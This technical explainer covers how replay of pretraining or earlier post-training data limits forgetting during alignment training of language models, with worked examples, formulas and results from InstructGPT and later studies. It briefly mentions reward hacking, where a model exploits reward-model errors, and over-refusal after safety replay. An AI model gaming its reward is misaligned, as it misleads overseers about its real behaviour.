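# Mixing pretraining data and replay into alignment training

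## Why alignment training causes forgetting, and what replay does about it

Replay, or rehearsal, means training a model on data from an earlier stage, or on similar data, while it learns something new. Developers of large language models use it because training a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or reason at length can make it worse at things it did well before. Forgetting is a drop in performance on earlier data or tasks caused by later training. Researchers call the capability lost to alignment training an alignment tax.

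*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this tax in InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI trained from GPT-3. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But even after the team took steps to reduce forgetting, InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (DROP and SQuAD) and on translation from French.

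### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. It predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and an optimizer adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token of such text, so lower is better. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that was given a sentence to complete about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar.

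All training after pretraining is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to imitate example responses. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on a far smaller and more uniform set of texts. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer has been changed to produce a single number. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and training raises the score of the response they prefer relative to the one they reject. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. Newer pipelines often add reinforcement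 learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model under enough pressure will find its errors. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model, often the SFT model. *KL* stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when they agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its standard form:

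$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is a response that the model π<sub>θ</sub> writes to it, *r* is the reward, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, KL<sub>*x*</sub> is the divergence between the two models' probabilities for responses to *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers only prompts in *D*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models whose developers left out the penalty.

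### Why a narrow update reaches other inputs

All of these stages change the same weights. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the current batch, and the calculation doesn't include the step's effect on outputs for other inputs. Those outputs change too, because every input passes through shared weights.

Fine-tuning often improves a model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data. More than 96% of the InstructGPT fine-tuning data was in English, yet the model learned to follow some instructions in other languages. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that its data rarely exercises. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%, and reading comprehension was among the abilities that suffered. This happened even though the reinforcement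 learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

Researchers knew about catastrophic forgetting long before language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) that made it well known. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five passes over the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen, and later Ratcliff (1990), attributed the difference to the networks' single set of shared weights, which also allows them to generalize.

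Large language models start from a better position than that network did, because they have already been pretrained on a large share of the written record. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington (1993) in which catastrophic interference disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new items then resembled what it had already learned. Pretraining may have a similar effect, which may be why InstructGPT lost points on benchmarks but not whole abilities. The transformer architecture alone does not prevent forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer of two million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in sequence, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

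The early remedy was rehearsal, which mixes some of the old items in with the new ones. Several groups tried different ways of choosing the old items, and French reports that all of them reduced forgetting. Robins (1995) dealt with the case where the old items no longer exist. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input–output pairs ("pseudopatterns") into the new training. The pairs approximate the function the network had learned, so training on them preserves that function, although less well than training on the original items does. This method is called pseudorehearsal, and self-generated replay, in which a language model writes its own replay text, descends from it.

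### What the KL penalty leaves free

A KL penalty also ties the new model to the old one, but it is not equivalent to replay, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model can only refuse a request or answer it. The new training set includes request A, "How do I break into a parked car?", but not request B, "How do I break out of a Python loop?" The model's log-odds of refusing each request are the sum of a weight both requests use, for the wording they share, and a weight only that request uses. Before training, the model refuses A with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.10.

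Reinforcement learning now gives a reward of 1 for refusing A and 0 for answering it, with a KL penalty at β = 0.28. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusing by e<sup>1/β</sup>, here about 36. For A, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Gradient steps on A move the shared weight and A's own weight by equal amounts, so each contributes a factor of 6. The shared factor also applies to B, where odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, so the model now refuses the Python question 40% of the time.

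| Probability of refusing | Before | β = 0.28 | β = 0.72 | β = 0.28, with replay of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the training set) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B (not in the training set) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The penalty was active throughout, but it compared old and new probabilities only at A. If the whole change had gone into A's own weight, A would have ended at the same 0.90, with the same reward and penalty, and B would have stayed at 0.10. The objective has the same value for both solutions, and training on A alone leads to the harmful one. A stronger penalty (β = 0.72) protects B somewhat, but only because the model learns less about A.

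Replay adds B to the objective. If the added term penalizes any departure from the old probabilities at B, the optimizer can lower B's own weight to offset the shared one, and A still reaches 0.90. This works because the model has a spare weight. With only the shared weight, A and B would move together, and replay could only trade one against the other. Marek and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in small language models that had little capacity left after training on a large amount of text.

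The results for InstructGPT fit the example. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient, the reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results, as one would expect if the problem was the choice of prompts rather than the reference model. Adding updates on pretraining text to PPO, a method they called PPO-ptx, worked better.

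None of this is an argument against KL divergence as a measure. The replay loss can itself be a KL divergence, so long as the inputs are old ones. Marek and colleagues write the general form as

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{downstream}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

where the downstream loss is the loss on the new data and λ is the replay coefficient, the number that multiplies the replay loss before it joins the main loss. For the replay loss they test both ordinary next-token prediction on the old data and a KL divergence from the old model on that data. Next-token prediction pulls the model towards the replay text, whatever the old model would have predicted there. The KL version holds the model to its old predictions.

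Drift on a new task's inputs can still predict forgetting on old tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), whose work Lambert summarizes, compared models after various kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning. They measured the KL divergence between each model and its starting point on the *new* task's inputs, and found that it predicted forgetting very well (R² = 0.96). The example shows the same pattern, since of the two runs without replay, the one that moves A further also moves B further. But a correlation across runs does not prevent any particular old behaviour from changing. Replay can also break the correlation. In the last column of the table, A has moved as far as in the second column, but B has not moved at all.

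The same work found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT at equal performance on the new task, and that the whole difference came from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. These responses are already fairly probable under the model, so each update changes its behavior only slightly. SFT on responses written by people or other models can change it much more. Other things being equal, then, an SFT stage on outside data is more likely to cause forgetting and has a greater need for replay.

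### What to replay, and what it protects

Developers can replay pretraining text, data from earlier post-training stages, or the model's own samples. Pretraining text covers the widest range of knowledge and language, but it is often enormous, proprietary or unavailable, and people who fine-tune someone else's released model rarely have it. Earlier post-training data (instruction examples, refusals, preference comparisons) is much smaller and already formatted as conversation, so training on it exercises the behaviours that post-training taught. Using the model's own samples requires no earlier training data, but they can only preserve what the model still does when they are generated.

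The best material to replay depends on what the model might lose. In the InstructGPT case, the developer is training for alignment and wants to keep capabilities, so pretraining text is the natural choice. But that text predates the alignment training, and a large amount could pull the model back towards behaviour the developer is trying to remove. In the other common case, the model is already aligned and someone trains it further, for example on medical questions or a programming language. Marek and colleagues note that such fine-tuning can erode safety and alignment behaviour along with reasoning and robustness. Here the material to replay is the earlier instruction and safety data. More of it should reinforce the alignment, but the model may learn less of the new subject or refuse too much. Advice about how much to replay is therefore hard to use unless it specifies the purpose.

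### What to measure

Evaluating a run requires scores for the new objective, old capabilities and alignment behaviour from before and after the run, and ideally the same scores from a matching run without replay. Good results on one of these are little evidence of good results on the others. When Marek and colleagues taught a small instruction-tuned Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, they checked for forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Replay with a KL loss kept those scores almost intact, but the tests did not measure whether the model still declined harmful requests.

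Alignment has to be measured separately from reward, even when it is the training objective, because a rising reward may only mean that the model is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and tested truthfulness, toxicity and bias separately. A single toxicity figure would have been inadequate because the results depended on the prompt. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

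Pretraining loss on held-out text is a quick first check on whether a model has kept its old capabilities, and benchmarks show whether a change in that loss matters for any task. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their post-training evaluations when they kept the set-up constant, so a one-point fall after a single run may be noise. Scores can also drop sharply when a model stops writing its answers in the format the test requires, which can be mistaken for forgetting.

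Even a real drop in performance on an old task doesn't show how much the network has forgotten. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg that measured how long a network took to relearn its old items. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered very quickly. Later studies found cases where more had been lost. A short retraining run on the old task can help distinguish the two.

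## Adding a pretraining loss to RLHF

PPO-ptx, the method that recovered much of what InstructGPT had lost, adds one term to the usual RLHF objective. Ouyang and colleagues maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first expectation is the standard RLHF objective, with the SFT model as the reference and the KL penalty written as a log-ratio for each response. At the team's setting of β = 0.02, a response that has become 1,000 times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses about 0.14 points of reward.

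The second expectation is the replay term, where *z* is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Raising the log-probability of *z* lowers the pretraining loss. The reward model never scores *z*, and no frozen model supplies a target for it. The team set the replay coefficient γ to 27.8; with γ = 0, the method is plain PPO.

### One update, step by step

Before reinforcement learning, the team made the starting model by fine-tuning GPT-3 for two passes over the human demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The paper does not specify whether the 10% is a share of examples or of tokens. The same model serves as π<sub>SFT</sub> in the KL penalty.

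The reinforcement learning run lasts 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one prompt, one response and its score. The prompt set has about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each comes up roughly eight times. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The model writes responses to 512 prompts. A reward model with six billion parameters scores them, and the KL penalty lowers the scores.
2. A second network, the value function, estimates the score to expect. PPO makes a response more probable if it did better than this estimate and less probable if it did worse.
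3. The program splits the 512 episodes into eight minibatches of 64.
4. For one minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move the probability of a token more than 20% away from its value at the start of the iteration.
5. It draws 512 random passages of pretraining text, computes the gradient of their log-probability, multiplies that gradient by 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer.
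6. The optimizer takes one step along the sum. The program then returns to step 4 with the next minibatch.

The model writes new responses after every eight optimizer steps, so the full run of 500 iterations has 4,000 steps. It has 256,000 episodes with eight pretraining examples each, for a total of 2,048,000 pretraining examples. If every example filled the model's context window of about 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 4 billion tokens. The replay fraction during reinforcement learning, counted in examples, is eight ninths, or 89%.

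A coefficient of 27.8 does not give pretraining text 27.8 times the influence of the reward, because the two gradients differ in size. Pretraining has already brought the pretraining loss close to a minimum, so the average gradient on such text should be small at first and grow as the model drifts. As an invented example, suppose a model has two weights, with PPO gradients of +2.0 and +1.0. The change in the second weight has started to harm predictions on ordinary text, and its pretraining gradient is −0.03. Without the coefficient, this gradient would barely affect the update. Multiplied by 27.8, it becomes −0.83, which reduces the second weight's combined gradient to +0.17. The first weight still moves by the full amount because predictions on ordinary text don't depend on it.

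The right multiplier depends on the scale of the reward and on the code, such as whether it sums or averages the log-probability over tokens. A team that copies InstructGPT's 27.8 into another codebase may therefore get a much stronger or weaker replay term than InstructGPT's.

### What the added term recovered

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks in two ways. A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the question, and a zero-shot prompt shows none. The three reading-comprehension tests (SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC) use an F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer. BLEU does something similar for translations. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, uses accuracy. These are the results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

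| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
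| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 | 117% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |

The last column divides the gain from PPO to PPO-ptx by the drop from GPT-3 to PPO. The SFT baseline, trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, is not the model the PPO runs started from.

PPO alone lowered the model's scores by 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 and 13 on few-shot translation. Adding the pretraining term (PPO-ptx) reversed all of the SQuADv2 drop and about three quarters of the translation drop, and the resulting model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and few-shot QuAC. On RTE, a set of 277 questions about whether a conclusion follows from a passage, PPO alone raised few-shot accuracy from GPT-3's 61% to 71%, and PPO-ptx raised it to 77%.

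Zero-shot DROP scores hardly recovered. The SFT baseline had already fallen to 15.79, so most of the loss may come from learning to answer like an assistant, before any reinforcement learning. DROP's scoring could explain part of it. For one question, about which age group had the second most people, the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied with a full sentence containing those words would be right but get only about half the F1 score. Few-shot prompts show the expected format, and with them the SFT baseline matched GPT-3 (35.85 against 35.27). The PPO model stayed well below both even with these prompts, so format alone is a less convincing explanation for its loss.

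The split between few-shot and zero-shot results is sharper in the smaller models. For the model with 6 billion parameters, the few-shot SQuADv2 score fell from 62.3 (GPT-3) to 52.3 (PPO) and recovered to 63.8 (PPO-ptx), while the zero-shot score fell from 58.7 to 47.4 and stayed at 47.2. The 1.3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. Replay of raw text may help less with zero-shot prompts because they look more like the customer instructions used in reinforcement learning, whereas few-shot prompts, with their repeated pattern of passage, question and answer, look more like pretraining documents. A developer who tests only few-shot performance could easily overestimate how much performance replay has preserved.

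Adding the pretraining loss had little effect on human preference ratings, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO at the larger model sizes on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 models.

### Setting the coefficient and the amount of text

The replay coefficient and the number of replayed examples are separate settings. The coefficient sets how strongly the pretraining loss affects the weight updates. If the code averages the pretraining gradient over the replayed examples, using more examples at the same coefficient only makes the gradient estimate more accurate.

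Ouyang and colleagues varied the pretraining loss coefficient on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At values of 20 or more, the performance regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP disappeared. Higher values also lowered the reward on validation prompts, and sensitivity to the coefficient differed from task to task. The team settled on 27.8 and found that it worked for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Human ratings did not seem to depend on the exact value.

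They then held the coefficient constant and varied the amount of pretraining text. With four pretraining examples per episode, the pretraining loss often rose throughout the run. Eight examples per episode doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. In preliminary tests, 32 gave better human ratings but made training several times longer, so they chose eight as a compromise.

The noise in an averaged gradient falls roughly with the square root of the number of examples, which helps to explain these results. With a ratio of four, each minibatch has 256 passages and about 1.4 times the noise of the chosen setting. With a ratio of 32, it has 2,048 passages and half the noise. The code multiplies both the signal and the noise by 27.8. A developer who replays fewer passages to save computation should therefore watch the pretraining loss on held-out text during the run. If the loss keeps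 rising, a larger coefficient may not help, because it would also amplify the noise.

Replay slowed forgetting but didn't stop it. When the team doubled the run to 512,000 episodes on the smallest model, with three random seeds, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The extra training had no visible benefit for that model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that for much of training, the gain in reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If that relation holds in long runs, doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence, and greater divergence tends to go with more forgetting. The last part of a long run may therefore cause the most forgetting for each unit of reward gained.

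The pretraining term also made training more stable. At 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10<sup>−6</sup> diverged, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the rate. The team also compared SFT starting models trained with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, over one and two passes. The 10% setting stood out in the human ratings, but they considered PPO's results fairly insensitive to the choice.

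### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

Raising β would be simpler than replay because it needs no pretraining data and no second gradient. In the failed attempt described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues used the smallest model, set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default.

The main reason is probably that, as in the example of the two requests, the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts.

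The two terms also measure distance in opposite directions. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out the relation in a survey. If *p* is the distribution of pretraining text, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\log p(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\log\pi_\theta(z)]$$

The first part depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. Raising the log-probability of pretraining text is therefore the same as lowering this divergence, which is called the forward KL because it averages over the data. The RLHF penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over text sampled from the new model.

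The difference matters most when a model stops doing something. Suppose the old model gave a bare one-line answer to a prompt 10% of the time, and the new model does so 0.1% of the time, with the proportions among its other answers unchanged. The reverse KL is 0.100 in natural-log units, and the forward KL is 0.367. If the one-line answer's probability falls to one in a million, the forward KL reaches 1.06, but the reverse KL rises only to 0.105, close to its limit. In practice the reverse penalty is weaker still, because training estimates it from the model's own samples, which will almost never include the lost behaviour. Pretraining text keeps supplying examples of old patterns, however improbable they have become under the new model.

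The InstructGPT experiments changed the inputs and the KL direction together, so they can't show how much each contributed. The team concluded that the distribution of pretraining data is critical. Separating the two effects would require a run with a reverse KL penalty on pretraining text.

PPO-ptx still needs a KL penalty, because replaying web text does not stop a model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes on customer prompts. With the pretraining term in place, human raters gave poor scores to models trained with a KL coefficient (β) of 0 or 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. InstructGPT's plain PPO runs used both clipping and a KL penalty, but the largest of them still lost 18 points on SQuADv2. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits PPO's constraints on the policy with preventing a destructive departure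 from pretrained knowledge, which may hold for outright collapse but not for smaller losses like this one.

### Whether other teams found the same tax

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters without mixing in pretraining data, which they listed as one difference from InstructGPT. Their small models scored much lower on standard benchmarks after RLHF. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average zero-shot score and left the few-shot average unchanged. The larger models did better than their untuned counterparts on all seven benchmarks except TriviaQA. The team suggested that large models are less vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting.

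InstructGPT's results do not fit that explanation well. Plain PPO lowered the few-shot SQuADv2 scores of the models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters by 10 to 11 points each, and the score of the model with 175 billion by 18. The largest model also lost the most in translation. Size may help in general, but it did not reduce the losses here.

A difference in the tests explains more of the conflict. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are multiple choice, with the exception of TriviaQA, which requires a freely written answer. None of them covers translation or extracting an answer from a passage, where InstructGPT lost most. The tests can't explain all of the conflict, because on HellaSwag, which both teams used, Anthropic's large models improved while GPT-3 with plain PPO lost three to four points. The training also differed. OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning,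 whereas Anthropic fine-tuned only with reinforcement learning, apart from a step that teaches the model to behave as if it had a fixed prompt. Nobody has established which of these differences mattered.

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, added a pretraining gradient to PPO to reduce the alignment tax in Alibaba's first Qwen models, and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. They found that, with their particular reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. This is nearly the reverse of InstructGPT, where reading comprehension was among the abilities that suffered most. The code result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that RLHF on ordinary conversation improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code.

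The Qwen team's advice on the replay term agrees with OpenAI's experience. The team says the pretraining data must far outnumber the PPO data. It also says that too large a coefficient considerably weakens alignment to the reward model, while too small a one barely reduces the alignment tax. However, the report gives no scores for runs with and without the term, and it omits both the coefficient and the data ratio. It is a useful second opinion from people who built such a system, but weaker evidence than the InstructGPT experiments.

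The three cases don't provide a rule for predicting which ability will suffer. They do support a low-effort approach in which a developer first runs RLHF with a moderate KL penalty, then tests reading, translation, code and mathematics, and adds pretraining text if an important ability has declined.

### Replay against weight averaging

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared replay with a method that needs no old data. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public. They fine-tuned it on conversations and then aligned it using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

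For most experiments, they replaced PPO with rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. To test a remedy for forgetting, they collected these top responses from all ten rounds and fine-tuned the starting model on them with the remedy applied.

The replay runs added randomly chosen pretraining text to the 400 million tokens of alignment data. The team tried amounts equal to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the alignment data, so the largest run replayed 1.6 billion tokens. The rival method, model averaging, does no further training. It takes the weights before alignment, θ<sub>0</sub>, and after it, θ<sub>1</sub>, and computes

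$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

for values of α between 0 and 1. A small α stays close to the old model and a large one keeps more of the alignment training. A developer can train once and try many values afterwards.

With both methods, preserving more of the model's old abilities means accepting less reward, so Lin and colleagues compared the scores each method could keep at a given level of reward. Replay did better on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), while averaging did better on common-sense questions and French-to-English translation. In separate PPO runs with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a better trade-off than the penalties did. This is consistent with the limits of the KL penalty reported in the InstructGPT paper.

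Lin and colleagues attribute the weakness of replay to thin coverage. OpenLLaMA's pretraining data has 1.2 trillion tokens, and a small sample may contain too little text for some abilities. They report the sample's share of the data as about 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, but their own token counts give 0.13% for the largest run. Thin coverage may well matter, but it seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because OpenAI also replayed a small sample of GPT-3's training data and recovered about three quarters of the lost translation performance.

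Another possible cause is that the replay Lin and colleagues tested was too weak to show what the method can do. Their weight only changed the amount of text, so a weight of 4 meant four times as much text in the batch. OpenAI used eight passages per episode and also multiplied their gradient by 27.8. The losses are on different scales, so an exact comparison is impossible.

Their measure of forgetting also favors averaging, because they defined the tax as the drop from the model *after* conversational fine-tuning. Averaging moves the weights straight back towards that model, while replay pulls them towards fitting the original pretraining text. Even so, the comparison makes averaging an obvious baseline. It takes almost no compute to try, and a replay run that doubles training time ought to beat it on the abilities the developer cares about.

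### Keeping or dropping the term since 2025

The experiments above, which used models from 2022 and 2023, remain the main published evidence on how to set the pretraining term. Post-training has changed since then. The standard objective in the survey by Wang and colleagues has a reward and a KL penalty but no pretraining loss, and its overview lists divergence and entropy as the regularization techniques.

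Many teams have also replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues found that DPO caused less forgetting than the other alignment methods they tried, which would reduce the need for replay. DPO still has an alignment tax, which *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce by choosing which preference pairs to train on. Its DPO objective has no pretraining term, but a developer could add one, because the pretraining gradient doesn't depend on how the alignment gradient is computed.

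Where the term survives, the data in it has often changed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a model from 2025, added an auxiliary loss of this type on selected high-quality samples. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the PPO-ptx formula to limit catastrophic forgetting, but the original pretraining data is unavailable, so it computes the "PTX" loss on the SFT dataset. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

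This protects the model's conversational habits and any skill the SFT examples cover. It is less likely to preserve French translation if the SFT set contains hardly any French.

The amount of pretraining data used in InstructGPT is also a poor guide to how much SFT data to replay. The run used about two million pretraining examples, but the SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, so drawing as many examples from it would repeat each one more than 150 times. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit, by validation loss, after a single pass. They continued to 16 passes because human raters still preferred the models trained for more passes.

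## How much pretraining data to mix into fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the new examples and the replayed pretraining text use the same next-token loss, so a developer can mix both in one training set and choose the proportions. Published replay proportions range from 1% to 60%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, how long they trained, and whether they wanted to protect old abilities or improve the new one.

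### Converting between a fraction and a coefficient

Suppose each training example comes from the pretraining data with probability *p*, and from the fine-tuning data otherwise. The expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{ft}} + p\,L_{\text{pt}} \;=\; (1-p)\Big[\,L_{\text{ft}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,L_{\text{pt}}\Big]$$

where *L*<sub>ft</sub> is the average loss on the fine-tuning data and *L*<sub>pt</sub> is the pretraining loss. The bracket has the same form as the general replay objective, with a replay coefficient of λ = *p*/(1 − *p*). In the other direction, *p* = λ/(1 + λ). The factor (1 − *p*) in front shrinks the whole gradient, which under plain gradient descent acts like a lower learning rate. Adam and similar optimizers divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so they mostly cancel it.

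| Replay fraction *p* | Replay coefficient λ | Steps needed to keep all the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 times as many |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 |
| 91% | 10 | 11 |

The last column, 1/(1 − *p*), applies when the developer keeps all the fine-tuning data and adds replay on top. The developer can instead hold the length of the run constant, so that replay displaces some of the new data. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) calls this compute-equivalent replay. A replay fraction means little without the training budget, because 50% replay can mean either a run twice as long or half as much new data.

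The conversion holds for the expected loss, but two runs with the same λ can still differ in noise. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues used one batch of new data and one batch of replay data at each step, with a coefficient on the replay loss. To save time in others, they mixed both kinds of sequence in a single batch and computed one loss. With 32 sequences per batch and *p* = 1%, about 72% of steps in a mixed run contain no replay data. A separate replay batch with λ = 0.01 contributes a little to every step, but it doubles the computation if the two batches are the same size.

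The replay fraction also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If fine-tuning examples average 200 tokens and pretraining documents average 2,000, a mix in which 10% of the examples are replay has about 53% replay tokens. When the code averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, the fraction to convert is 53%, which gives a λ of about 1.1. When it averages within each example first, the fraction is 10%, which gives a λ of 0.11. Many SFT programs also skip the loss on prompt tokens, in which case the token count should exclude them.

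The formula doesn't apply to PPO-ptx. Its coefficient of 27.8 would give a replay fraction of 97%, but that number is meaningless because the formula needs two average losses of the same kind, so that drawing an example more often is the same as giving it more weight. In PPO-ptx, the other term is a reward with a KL penalty, and its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward and the KL coefficient by ten leaves the best policy for that term unchanged but cuts the relative weight of the pretraining term to a tenth.

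### The evidence that 1% is enough

The most systematic measurements come from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025). They pretrained GPT-2-style models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text from the Pile, a public collection. These included emails, legal opinions, computer code, English Wikipedia and DM Mathematics, which contains school-style mathematics questions.

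The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the replay fraction was 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%. The combinations made 1,500 runs in total. Every sequence had the same length, so the replay fraction is the same whether counted in tokens or examples. Models soon overfit a small fine-tuning set, so the team measured each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from the new domain.

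They found that this formula predicts the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

*L*<sup>0</sup><sub>pt</sub> is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, *D*<sub>ft</sub> is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and *N* is the number of parameters. The team fitted the constants *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β separately for each domain. (This β is not the KL coefficient.) More fine-tuning data causes more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. Larger models forget less. In the formula, a model with replay forgets as much as a model 1 + *Bp* times as large without replay.

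Bethune and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, mixing in 1% pretraining data is enough to mitigate forgetting. The replay fraction had so little effect on the fine-tuning loss on the new domain that they left it out of their formula for that loss. In some cases, such as fine-tuning on 900,000 tokens of emails, a small amount of replay improved the loss on held-out text by delaying overfitting.

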